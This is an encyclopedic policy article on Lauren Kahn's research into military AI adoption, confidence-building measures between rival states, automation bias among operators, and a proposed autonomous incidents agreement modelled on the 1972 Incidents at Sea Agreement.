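# Lauren Kahn's work on military AI and confidence-building measures

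## Who Lauren Kahn is and what confidence-building measures are

Lauren Kahn is an American defense analyst who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence. She argues that the United States should adopt military AI quickly and also agree with its rivals on modest, mostly non-binding steps that make accidents and misunderstandings between them less likely. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, or CBMs. Kahn wrote much of this work with Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and they developed several of its central ideas together.

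Kahn holds a bachelor's degree in international relations and a master's in computer and information technology, both from the University of Pennsylvania, and was a research fellow at Perry World House, the university's global policy think tank. By December 2021 she was writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another think tank. She was still a fellow there in June 2023, when the magazine Foreign Affairs published her *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023). By January 2024, when *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (2024) appeared on the website Lawfare, she had moved to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also lent her to the Pentagon's policy office for force development and emerging capabilities. That assignment probably ended by mid-2025, though none of the biographies cited here gives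 a start or end date. CSET's staff page, *Lauren Kahn*, lists it as current but is probably out of date. Her biography in the *Author archives* of LLRX, a research website that carried an article of hers in April 2026, describes it as past. In June 2025, CSET's *Fixing the Pentagon's Broken Innovation Pipeline* (2025) credited her with an op-ed that attacked the Pentagon's budget process and that a serving Pentagon official would be unlikely to sign. In February 2026, CFR listed her only as a CSET analyst beside Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

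### What counts as a confidence-building measure

A CBM is an arrangement in which states share information or follow agreed conduct so that they are less likely to misread each other. A government can adopt one alone, with a single rival or with many other states. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), follows the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in dividing CBMs into four kinds. States can exchange information and keep lines of communication open; admit inspectors and observers; set "rules of the road" for military operations; and limit the readiness and operations of their forces.

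Horowitz and Scharre use the term "arms control" for agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons or features of weapons. A CBM, by contrast, mostly doesn't restrict a state's arsenal. A ban is a form of arms control that sets the limit at zero. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which can exist without any document.

Suppose two navies fly armed drones over a disputed sea. If they agree to keep no more than fifty each, that is arms control, and if they agree to keep none, that is a ban. If they set no limit but tell each other when and where the drones will patrol, that is a confidence-building measure (CBM). If, twenty years later, captains everywhere expect such notice and protest when they don't get it, the practice has become a norm. Kahn wants CBMs to become norms. She describes them as cumulative: each covers a small area, they reinforce one another,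 and over time they produce norms.

Her examples come from the Cold War. In his 1955 Open Skies proposal, President Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union reciprocal flights over each country's territory. The Washington–Moscow hotline, agreed in June 1963, let the two countries' leaders talk directly in a crisis. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 called on its signatories to announce major troop movements and maneuvers in advance. Kahn, who also includes the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement on naval encounters, argues that these measures worked because each addressed one narrow part of the same problem, the risk that one side would misread the other. Her argument is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the hotline. Open Skies also never operated during the Cold War. Moscow rejected it, and a treaty of that name followed only in 1992.

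### Accident, inadvertent escalation, unintentional conflict

In "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures" (*The Washington Quarterly*, October 2021), Horowitz and Kahn distinguish three dangers of AI: accidents, inadvertent escalation and unintentional conflict. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, restates them in a footnote. An accident occurs when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation occurs when leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and worsen a tense situation, without expecting the other side to see their action as escalation. Unintentional conflict becomes more likely when uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave keeps a state from signaling clearly to its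 adversary, so the two may end up fighting even if neither government wanted to.

A hypothetical encounter shows how they differ. Two countries, Arda and Belmar, dispute a strait, and Arda sends an uncrewed patrol aircraft over it. If the navigation software fails and the aircraft crashes into a Belmari frigate, the crash is an accident.

Suppose instead that the software works perfectly. Arda's commander has told the aircraft to follow every warship at close range, which he regards as routine surveillance. The frigate's captain sees preparations for an attack and shoots the aircraft down, and both fleets go on alert. This is inadvertent escalation, because the commander's own choice made matters worse in a way he did not foresee.

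Now suppose Arda's government wants to calm things down and has the aircraft circle at a distance as a sign of restraint. Belmar's officers cannot tell whether a person or the software chose that path, or whether the aircraft will stay on it. They discount the signal, assume the worst and open fire, and Arda's ships fire back. This is an unintentional conflict, because both governments wanted to avoid a fight.

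The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better testing before deployment might have prevented the crash, but it would not have helped the commander, who needed to know what Belmar regards as threatening, or the government whose signal went unread, which needed a channel to explain itself. In practice the categories also overlap, since an accidental crash may lead to war if the frigate's captain takes it for an attack.

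### The argument for limited transparency

The case for CBMs rests on three premises. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across many activities, so a total ban is impractical. A military AI failure can look like a hostile act. Rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither chose. Limited transparency can therefore make both rivals safer without requiring either to give up the technology.

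Kahn compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a Patriot missile or an aircraft carrier. Armed forces use it for payroll, recruiting and maintenance as well as for intelligence and targeting, and much of it comes from commercial companies. Horowitz made the same point at a 2021 CNAS panel, *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, when he said "it's not like we had arms control for electricity." In June 2025 he and Kahn wrote in the online magazine AI Frontiers that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for governing AI, because it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

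If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, states cannot ban military AI as a whole, but whether they should ban particular uses, such as one class of autonomous weapon, remains open. States cannot ban chemistry, yet most of them have agreed to ban chemical weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article in the Texas National Security Review, accepts that a total prohibition on military AI is unworkable but argues that states could prohibit some applications, provided that they know exactly which uses are off limits and can verify that others comply. Compliance is difficult to verify in software, but the article suggests that states might manage it for some uses. Kahn does not really dispute that narrower bans remain an open question. She treats the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons as a useful complement to CBMs, but objects that they cover only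 a fraction of what militaries do with AI.

The claim that failures can look hostile is based on how machine-learning systems fail. Kahn calls these systems brittle, meaning that one may perform flawlessly in tests and then behave unexpectedly in the field if its training data was biased or insufficient, or after deliberate tampering. In *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (2022), an article on AI and nuclear accidents, she adds that it may be hard to tell whether an automated act was planned, particularly if the state using the system understands it poorly.

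Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that governments have never been sure whether a rival's local commander was following orders. In the War of 1812, armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after the peace treaty was signed because word traveled slowly. Autonomy adds doubt about whether any human intended the act at all. Horowitz and Scharre also argued that soldiers can apply loose guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and that even the most advanced AI systems could not. That was a fair description in 2021, but current AI models can follow loosely worded instructions, though it is unclear how reliably they would do so in a crisis at sea. The doubt about intention remains, because a frigate captain cannot see what instructions an approaching drone has been given.

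The argument depends mostly on the shared interest. Horowitz and Scharre say this interest led to the hotline, because after the Cuban Missile Crisis Washington and Moscow both recognized that war might come and wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision, not a misunderstanding. Kahn applied the same reasoning to AI and nuclear weapons in November 2022, during the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, arguing that the war made the shared interest clearer.

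Later CBMs have a mixed record, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge. India and China had several for their disputed Himalayan border, but their troops still clashed there in 2020. Both sides generally kept to agreements against using firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths. In cyberspace, governments could not agree on basic definitions, some wanted no limits at all, and effective norms did not develop. CBMs for military AI could succeed or fail. Almost any government wants to avoid an accidental war, but far fewer want it enough to tell a rival the truth about their own drones. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China appeared increasingly detached from one of the major international dialogues on military AI.

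CBMs appeal to Horowitz and Kahn because they can work without states having to reveal much. In *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2021, they told the incoming administration that it could foster cooperation to reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict while still pursuing American military leadership. Shoker and colleagues list several advantages over treaties: negotiation is easier with fewer parties, governments stake less of their credibility, and they can amend or discard a measure as the technology changes. They credit Horowitz and Kahn with observing that CBMs can start small and build into formal rules. But a measure that a government can easily discard offers the least protection in a crisis that tempts the government to discard it.

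Openness also carries risks. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, point out that a state that explains how to keep AI weapons within safe limits may help an adversary field more effective ones. It would have to weigh that risk against the danger of facing an adversary whose weapons are unreliable. They suggest that militaries publish how they test such systems but withhold the technical details, much as the United States discloses its process for reviewing new weapons but not individual reviews. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a state that gives up a capability because it believes its rivals are following a code of conduct will be exposed if they are cheating.

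### Whether Cold War methods carry over

In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the journal Orbis, Horowitz, Kahn and Casey Mahoney (2020) analyzed the conditions that led to the early CBMs of the Cold War and concluded that such measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them. Part of the difficulty is that states cannot be certain how a new military technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until it has seen combat. The article therefore presents international dialogue as a way to speed up learning, a more modest aim than stopping a crisis.

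Regan and Davidovic argue that the old tools fit AI poorly. Satellites can photograph tanks, but nobody can tell by looking at a weapon whether AI guides it, because the difference is in the software. Even an accurate picture of a rival's systems may soon be out of date. AI also has so many uses that no government can follow them all. And states have little experience with AI-enabled weapons on which to base a shared view of the risks, whereas the Cold War powers could draw on experience with their own weapons when they negotiated.

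Experience with military AI is still limited, but there is more of it than in 2020. Kahn pointed in 2024 to the use of AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and in an article that LLRX carried in April 2026, she and Horowitz described how groups aligned with Iran were using small piloted attack drones against American forces. But the United States and China did not confront each other in these wars, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cuban Missile Crisis less than a year before they agreed on the hotline. The drone attacks also show a limit of any arrangement between governments, since a militia that buys drone parts commercially has no reason to give notice of its patrols. Shoker and colleagues note that most developers of foundation models, the large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT, are not governments, so many CBMs would have to involve private companies too.

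Cold War confidence-building measures should carry over to military AI better as rules about how machines behave than as assurances about their software, because rivals can check behavior more easily. Advance notice of a troop movement is useful partly because the other side can watch and see whether the notice was true. Similarly, if a country promises to keep autonomous systems out of a particular area, one of the measures Horowitz and Scharre consider, radar can often show where its drones flew. If it promises that the drones' software passed rigorous tests, a rival has to take that on trust.

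## Adopting military AI quickly without causing accidents

The soldiers who operate a drone also have to trust that someone tested its software properly. *A Force for the Future*, an essay by Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin in the May/June 2022 issue of Foreign Affairs, is about how long an armed force should spend on testing when a competitor may be moving faster. They argue that rivals may overtake the United States if it adopts AI too slowly, but that it may field unreliable systems that cause deadly accidents if it moves too fast. They consider moving too slowly the larger risk.

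### The case for speed

Horowitz and colleagues' main example of slow adoption is a series of aircraft. From 2003 the US Air Force and Navy worked together on the X-45 and X-47A, stealthy, partly autonomous prototypes for surveillance and strikes. Many military leaders saw them as a threat to the F-35 fighter, and the Air Force dropped out. The Navy then paid for a more impressive prototype, the X-47B, but eventually dropped that too and chose an unarmed aircraft that could do far less. They also say that new technology took about five years on average to get from the laboratory to the battlefield in the early 1960s, and a decade or more by 2022. They blame this slowness on past success, as with Britain's navy, which invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mostly to spot for battleships, while Japan used carriers to launch attacks.

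They write that China, the rival they have in mind, had invested about as much as the United States in AI research but was building the results into its plans and forces more aggressively, and was already using AI to war-game a conflict over Taiwan. Kahn had made similar points in two earlier pieces that drew on the Pentagon's 2021 report on Chinese military power. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *How New Tech Will Shape China's Military*, a CFR post, explained how Beijing was using autonomous systems, quantum technology and cyber operations to challenge American interests in the Indo-Pacific. Kahn (2022), in *What the Defense Department's 2021 China Military Power Report Tells Us*, described a Communist Party increasingly public about its technological goals and deadlines. Published goals are good evidence of ambition but weaker evidence of what Chinese units can do. The Pentagon also has an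 interest in describing a Chinese threat, because it wants money to meet it.

Four years later the Pentagon had orders to become an "AI-first" force, but the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) still found various barriers that would slow it down. AI was playing a growing role in intelligence analysis and in helping commanders make decisions, while physical autonomous systems were proving harder to adopt widely. The complaint about slowness is therefore more accurate for drones and vehicles than for software.

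### Accidents and the proposed remedies

Horowitz, Kahn and Resnick Samotin worry about accidents caused by ordinary algorithms in situations their designers did not foresee. In 2003 the automated system of an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a US F-18 as an enemy aircraft. The operators did not correct the error, and the pilot died. A mistaken strike on another country could also look deliberate, which is the danger that confidence-building measures address.

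The essay plays down more dramatic fears, and this part has dated. It said that even optimistic forecasts put the machine intelligence needed for "Terminator-style" weapons more than half a century away, but AI has since advanced much faster than that implied. A weapon also doesn't need general intelligence to choose its own targets. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to hunt radar transmitters without further human approval for decades. Horowitz and colleagues also argued that anyone who wanted to kill on a mass scale could do it more cheaply and reliably with traditional weapons than with swarms of autonomous ones. The low-cost, semi-autonomous drones now used in Ukraine and the Middle East weaken the argument about price.

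Their remedy is to vary the pace across the three stages of innovation, which they call invention, incubation and implementation. The military should invent and experiment quickly, because a failed prototype does little harm, and then test a system thoroughly before putting it into service. Examiners could feed it complex or false information and see whether it produces, for example, an order to strike a friendly aircraft. Operators would learn from the error rates in these tests when to question the machine.

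Good tests need good data, but Pentagon units collect data separately and store it in different ways. In 2022 the department was putting data and AI under a single chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Horowitz, Kahn and Resnick Samotin welcomed this but warned that it would fail unless the new official had the authority to overcome bureaucratic resistance in the military services. They also wanted the department to hire more technical staff, coordinate the 28 or more organizations working on innovation more closely, and reward program managers for how many experiments they ran rather than how many succeeded.

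One of their suggestions fits badly with Kahn's work on CBMs. They propose that the Pentagon take advantage of the Chinese military's close watch on American projects by selectively revealing prototypes, including failures, so that China pursues flawed designs and stays unsure what the United States will deploy. But CBMs depend on rivals believing what they tell each other. A Chinese officer who knows that the United States reveals prototypes to mislead him would have reason to doubt an American notice about where US drones will patrol. The United States could perhaps bluff about research and be honest about operations, but the essay does not make that distinction.

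The Pentagon has since adopted the essay's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk, though perhaps not its safeguards. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes a memorandum that tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system does what people intend. Horowitz and colleagues had wanted every system to pass rigorous tests before it entered service. According to Inkstick, a hostile critic, the memorandum treats procedural safeguards as liabilities and measures success by the rate of adoption.

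### When people trust the machine too much

Testing an AI system helps only if the operator knows when to doubt its output. Operators may rely on the output more than they should, which is called automation bias, or reject output they should trust, which is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), later published in International Studies Quarterly. Their sample was about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

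Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds a "team member" then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

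People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch on AI advice in harder rounds, and about 1.7 points more likely when the AI was described as extensively tested. Those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every one right.

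These figures measure reliance rather than bias, because they count everyone who switched to the AI's answer, including people who corrected a mistake by doing so. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, hardly better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the finding that experts are better balanced is based on very few real experts.

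Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Their later work suggests otherwise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the young civilians in 9.0 percent. For just the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, a detail that made almost no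 difference to the young civilians.

The cadets did no better than the public on algorithm aversion. The study counted them as rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, compared with 45.1 percent for the public. This probably overstates their distrust. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that cadets kept their original answer nearly nine times out of ten when the advice was correct. They had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so many of them presumably agreed with the AI already and had no reason to change their answers.

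The researchers assigned labels such as "AI" or "extensively tested" at random, so the survey experiment can show how people respond to them. It cannot show that West Point's training made the cadets more careful, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and chatbots had become common in between. They were volunteers filling in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so their answers are weak evidence of how a tired officer would act in the middle of a war. The test also does not measure errors in which an operator fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

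*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 CSET brief by Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organizations. It examines accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defenses. Training operators may do little to fix a confusing cockpit or a bad procedure. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice with the Patriot batteries in 2003 favored the automated settings, and that two accidents that year killed three people.

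The Navy had made the opposite mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In both cases people were there to catch the error. Governments often promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a given action before a system can take it, but this guarantees little about the quality of the person's decision. Kahn called the human in the loop a myth in the title of *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (November 2025).

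More accurate systems may not solve the problem of automation bias, because operators have little reason to check a system that has been right every time so far. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Wide adoption or superintelligence

By 2025 the debate had shifted from how fast to adopt AI to which AI goals to pursue. Horowitz and Kahn's *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in Foreign Affairs in September 2025, opens with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, comparing his company's work to the Manhattan Project before the release of GPT-5. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds human cognition. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the limits of existing AI made superintelligence unlikely in the near term. They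 wanted the United States to stop chasing it and to spread the AI it already had through government and industry, as China was doing.

Events have weakened the forecast. By November 2025 Kahn was writing that feats arguably comparable to the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol were becoming increasingly common. Her example was a gold medal for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at an international programming contest, and AI has kept advancing quickly since. If AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead at the frontier could pull far ahead, and one that had concentrated on adoption might be left with outdated tools despite having excellent procedures for using them. Success in a contest is still some way from superintelligence, though, and few military decisions have such clear rules.

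The case for adoption doesn't really depend on the forecast. An army that cannot organize its data or train its staff to use today's models will not get much out of better ones. It is also unclear how much frontier development draws resources away from military adoption, since private companies pay for most of that development and sell the results to the government. Rapid progress is a bigger problem for Kahn's argument about safety. Kahn observed in November 2025 that companies were making benchmarks obsolete faster than anyone could devise better ones. If a military tests a model for a year before fielding it, the model may be out of date by then, but updating it every month means repeating the tests each time.

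### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Micah Erfan (2026) reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, though other counts are higher. In the same war, American commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps find and process targets. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven had earlier let about twenty people match a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

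Erfan's headline goes further than the reporting beneath it. He summarizes a Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Unni Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the basic problem was that the site had changed and the military had not adequately updated its file. CNN reported that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Vaso Sgourdou (2026) of HuffPost Greece. Within a month of the strike, Katie Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, though this was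 an outsider's interpretation.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. AI's role in the strike therefore remains unsettled. Outdated records can mislead people even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps and databases.

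If the reported causes are right, the strike supports the 2022 essay's case for better data more than its reliance on testing. A targeting system that accurately retrieves a wrong record would pass most tests of its software. To catch the error, someone had to compare the record with recent pictures of the site, and a faster process with fewer staff leaves less time for that. Kahn and colleagues, writing in May 2026 about military AI in general, warned that procedures can require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the fault would lie with the senior officers who set the procedures, and more training for the operators would not fix the problem.

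## A proposed agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems

Kahn opens *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* with a collision between an American surveillance drone and a Russian fighter jet. On March 14, 2023, two Russian jets intercepted the drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, in international airspace over the Black Sea. They harassed it for nearly half an hour, flying close and dumping fuel on its wings and sensors, until one hit its propeller. Its operators then had to crash it into the sea.

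The Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023) describes the collision as the first direct physical contact between the two countries' forces since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry denied its jets had touched the drone, though Moscow soon gave both pilots medals. An Air Force official quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Su-27 Collided With U.S. MQ-9 Over Black Sea* said that the Air Force's European headquarters had not spoken to the Russians directly. American diplomats were talking to the Foreign Ministry and planned to summon the Russian ambassador.

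People controlled the Reaper throughout the encounter and could tell Washington what they had done and why. If software had been flying it, the developers would have had to decide in advance how it should react to a jet dumping fuel on it, a situation they might never have imagined. The drone might have held its course, or turned sharply to escape and hit the jet. If the Russian pilot had died, Moscow would have had to guess whether the United States had ordered the turn. American officials might not have known why the drone turned either, because its records would have been at the bottom of the Black Sea. Kahn warns that states have no established procedure for such a case.

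The real collision only partly illustrates her worry, because the Russian pilots seem to have harassed the drone deliberately. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, writes in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that CBMs probably would not have prevented it. Jonathan Panter, in *Escalation in uncrewed situations*, argues that the Russians probably understood that the United States was unlikely to retaliate, since wrecking a drone is less serious than killing people. The lack of a crew may therefore have kept the incident small. An agreement would be more useful after a collision that nobody intended, especially one in which a drone killed someone.

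### From the 1972 agreement to Kahn's proposal

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed one another at sea for much of the 1960s, and some of the ships collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to make these encounters safer. Captains had to keep clear of the ships they were shadowing and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at them. Pilots could not perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side had to give notice of activities that might endanger others, normally three to five days ahead. After a collision the two sides exchanged information through their naval attachés, and officers met every year to review what had happened. The agreement did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they sailed.

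The agreement relied heavily on collision rules and signals that sailors already used. Shugart's CNAS report, *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), credits it with fewer and less severe collisions and near-collisions, though Soviet warships still bumped American ships in the Black Sea in 1988. The agreement offers drones little protection because its definition of aircraft covers only manned ones. Shugart notes that the Russian jets would have violated it if the Reaper had carried a crew. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, a University of Maryland paper, examines it alongside a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. The later agreement restricted the harmful use of lasers and interference with command networks, which are closer to the ways a military might disable a drone.

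Kahn's Autonomous Incidents Agreement would apply the 1972 approach to encounters and accidents involving autonomous military systems. States would agree on basic rules of conduct and on a way to explain themselves when something went wrong. They would also agree on who is responsible for an accident and on what Kahn calls "off-ramps", ways for governments to step back from a conflict that neither side wants.

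Suppose Arda and Belmar, the two countries disputing a strait, had signed such an agreement before Arda's patrol aircraft crashed into the Belmari frigate. Arda could use the agreed channel to report that the navigation software had failed. It could accept responsibility for the damage and ground similar aircraft until engineers found the fault. Belmar's leaders might still doubt the explanation, but they could demand compensation and wait to see whether the other aircraft stayed on the ground before deciding whether to retaliate.

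The idea of such an agreement predates Kahn's essay. Horowitz and Scharre described an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their January 2021 CNAS report, as one of several options they offered for discussion without specifically advocating any. They wanted to make the behavior of autonomous systems more predictable, and compared these systems to warships and privateers in the age of sail, whose captains spent long periods out of contact with their governments. Prize law governed which ships those captains could attack, how they had to mark their own and how they had to treat captured crews.

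Horowitz and Scharre write that, ideally, a state would harm itself by breaking the rules. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. They suggest that a government could announce that its armed drones will fire only if fired on first. If every government did the same and kept its word, no drone would start a battle. But prize law also shows how such rules can fail. Submarines in the First World War had to surface to obey it, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A small drone that waits to be fired on may not survive to fire back, so its owner would face a similar temptation to break the rule.

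Kahn turned the option into a recommendation and gave more attention to what happens after an accident. She also argued that 2023 was a good time to start. AI was mature enough for militaries to use it in combat, as in Ukraine, but the form of future systems was still uncertain enough for states to influence. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, was already working on model regulations for uncrewed aircraft, and AI companies seemed willing to regulate themselves to some extent. The aviation work is the more relevant of the two, although military drones, unlike civilian aircraft, are often meant to avoid detection.

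Responsibility is the hardest part of Kahn's proposal to model on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the navies a way to discuss a collision but no rule for deciding who should pay. A government that admits its software failed also reveals something about its weaknesses to a rival. One solution would be to make the owner of an autonomous system pay for any damage it does, whatever the cause. Space law already works this way for satellites that fall to Earth. The Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after one of its nuclear-powered satellites crashed there in 1978.

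Horowitz returned to the proposal in 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review. He describes the agreement mainly as a forum for sharing information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and suggests building it on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

### A crisis in the South China Sea, 2030

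The most detailed work on the idea began in 2023, when Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. It also advised a German fund to give another $100,000. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the workshop that CNAS held in Washington that year for officials, military officers, AI experts and scholars. One participant thought people had spent more hours on CBMs for autonomous and uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. The subject was becoming urgent because the Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years.

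Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran an exercise set in 2030. In the scenario, China is holding live-fire drills around the disputed Spratly Islands, and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides have deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The participants split into groups and played out the crisis with different CBMs already in place, to see how much the measures helped.

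They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to join or broke its word. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart gives several reasons. The United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on Beijing and let Washington frame the debate. American craft would at least not add to the confusion, just as a careful driver has fewer accidents even among reckless ones.

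The comparison with driving is persuasive for accidental collisions. The point about programming is weaker, because if the United States would behave this way anyway, the declaration changes only what others expect of it. Shugart acknowledges that Beijing might also distrust the declaration because Washington had moved first. The exercise gives limited evidence about how China would react, since the participants were judging an imaginary crisis and Founders Pledge's description of the guests mentions no Chinese officials.

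In his March 2024 CNAS report, Shugart recommends moving in stages. The United States would begin by declaring, with allies such as Japan and Australia if possible, that it will apply existing safety rules to its uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small changes to its agreements with China through their existing maritime talks. A fuller agreement could follow, which would provide radio frequencies for crewed and uncrewed craft to communicate, discourage each side from blinding the other's navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft. Shugart also proposes a signal for a craft that is out of control, and areas where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed during a crisis.

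Either side could suspend most of these measures at any time, and Shugart reports that the exercises suggested CBMs might not work in a full-blown crisis. He adds that drones can make a crisis safer because a government can shoot one down to show resolve without killing anyone. A strict rule against attacking drones would remove that option. An agreement that mainly protected people from drones would partly avoid this problem, though it would not have protected the Reaper.

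### What a rival can check

Shugart bases his rules for drone boats on what a rival can observe. His CNAS report lists a boat's position and movements, its lights and markings, the information it broadcasts and, in some cases, whether it carries weapons. Outsiders cannot readily check whether the boat is autonomous, when it would open fire in an emergency, or which government controls it.

The CNAS project therefore covered all uncrewed craft, including those with remote pilots. Founders Pledge defends this choice by arguing that many remotely piloted craft may have an autonomous mode for when they lose contact with their operators. Whether such a craft counted as autonomous would then depend on whether someone was jamming its radio link at the time.

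Writing the rules this way makes cheating easier to detect, but a rival still cannot tell whether anyone intended what a drone did. In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre considered having militaries mark their drones with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they were, but admitted that states would need strong reasons to mark them honestly. Even an honest marking could mislead, because many systems switch between modes.

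Shugart's signal for a craft that is out of control has a similar weakness, since a government could send it to excuse a deliberate attack. But a government that often claimed to have lost control of its drones would make them look unreliable. When the signal was true, nearby ships could use it to get out of the way.

### Gaps in the existing rules

The United States and China agreed on a memorandum in 2014 that set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and they added a supplement on air-to-air encounters in 2015. They also take part in the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding set of rules that Pacific navies adopted in 2014. Shugart finds that the memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships, because it defines a military vessel by reference to the code and to Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which says that a warship has a crew under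 military discipline.

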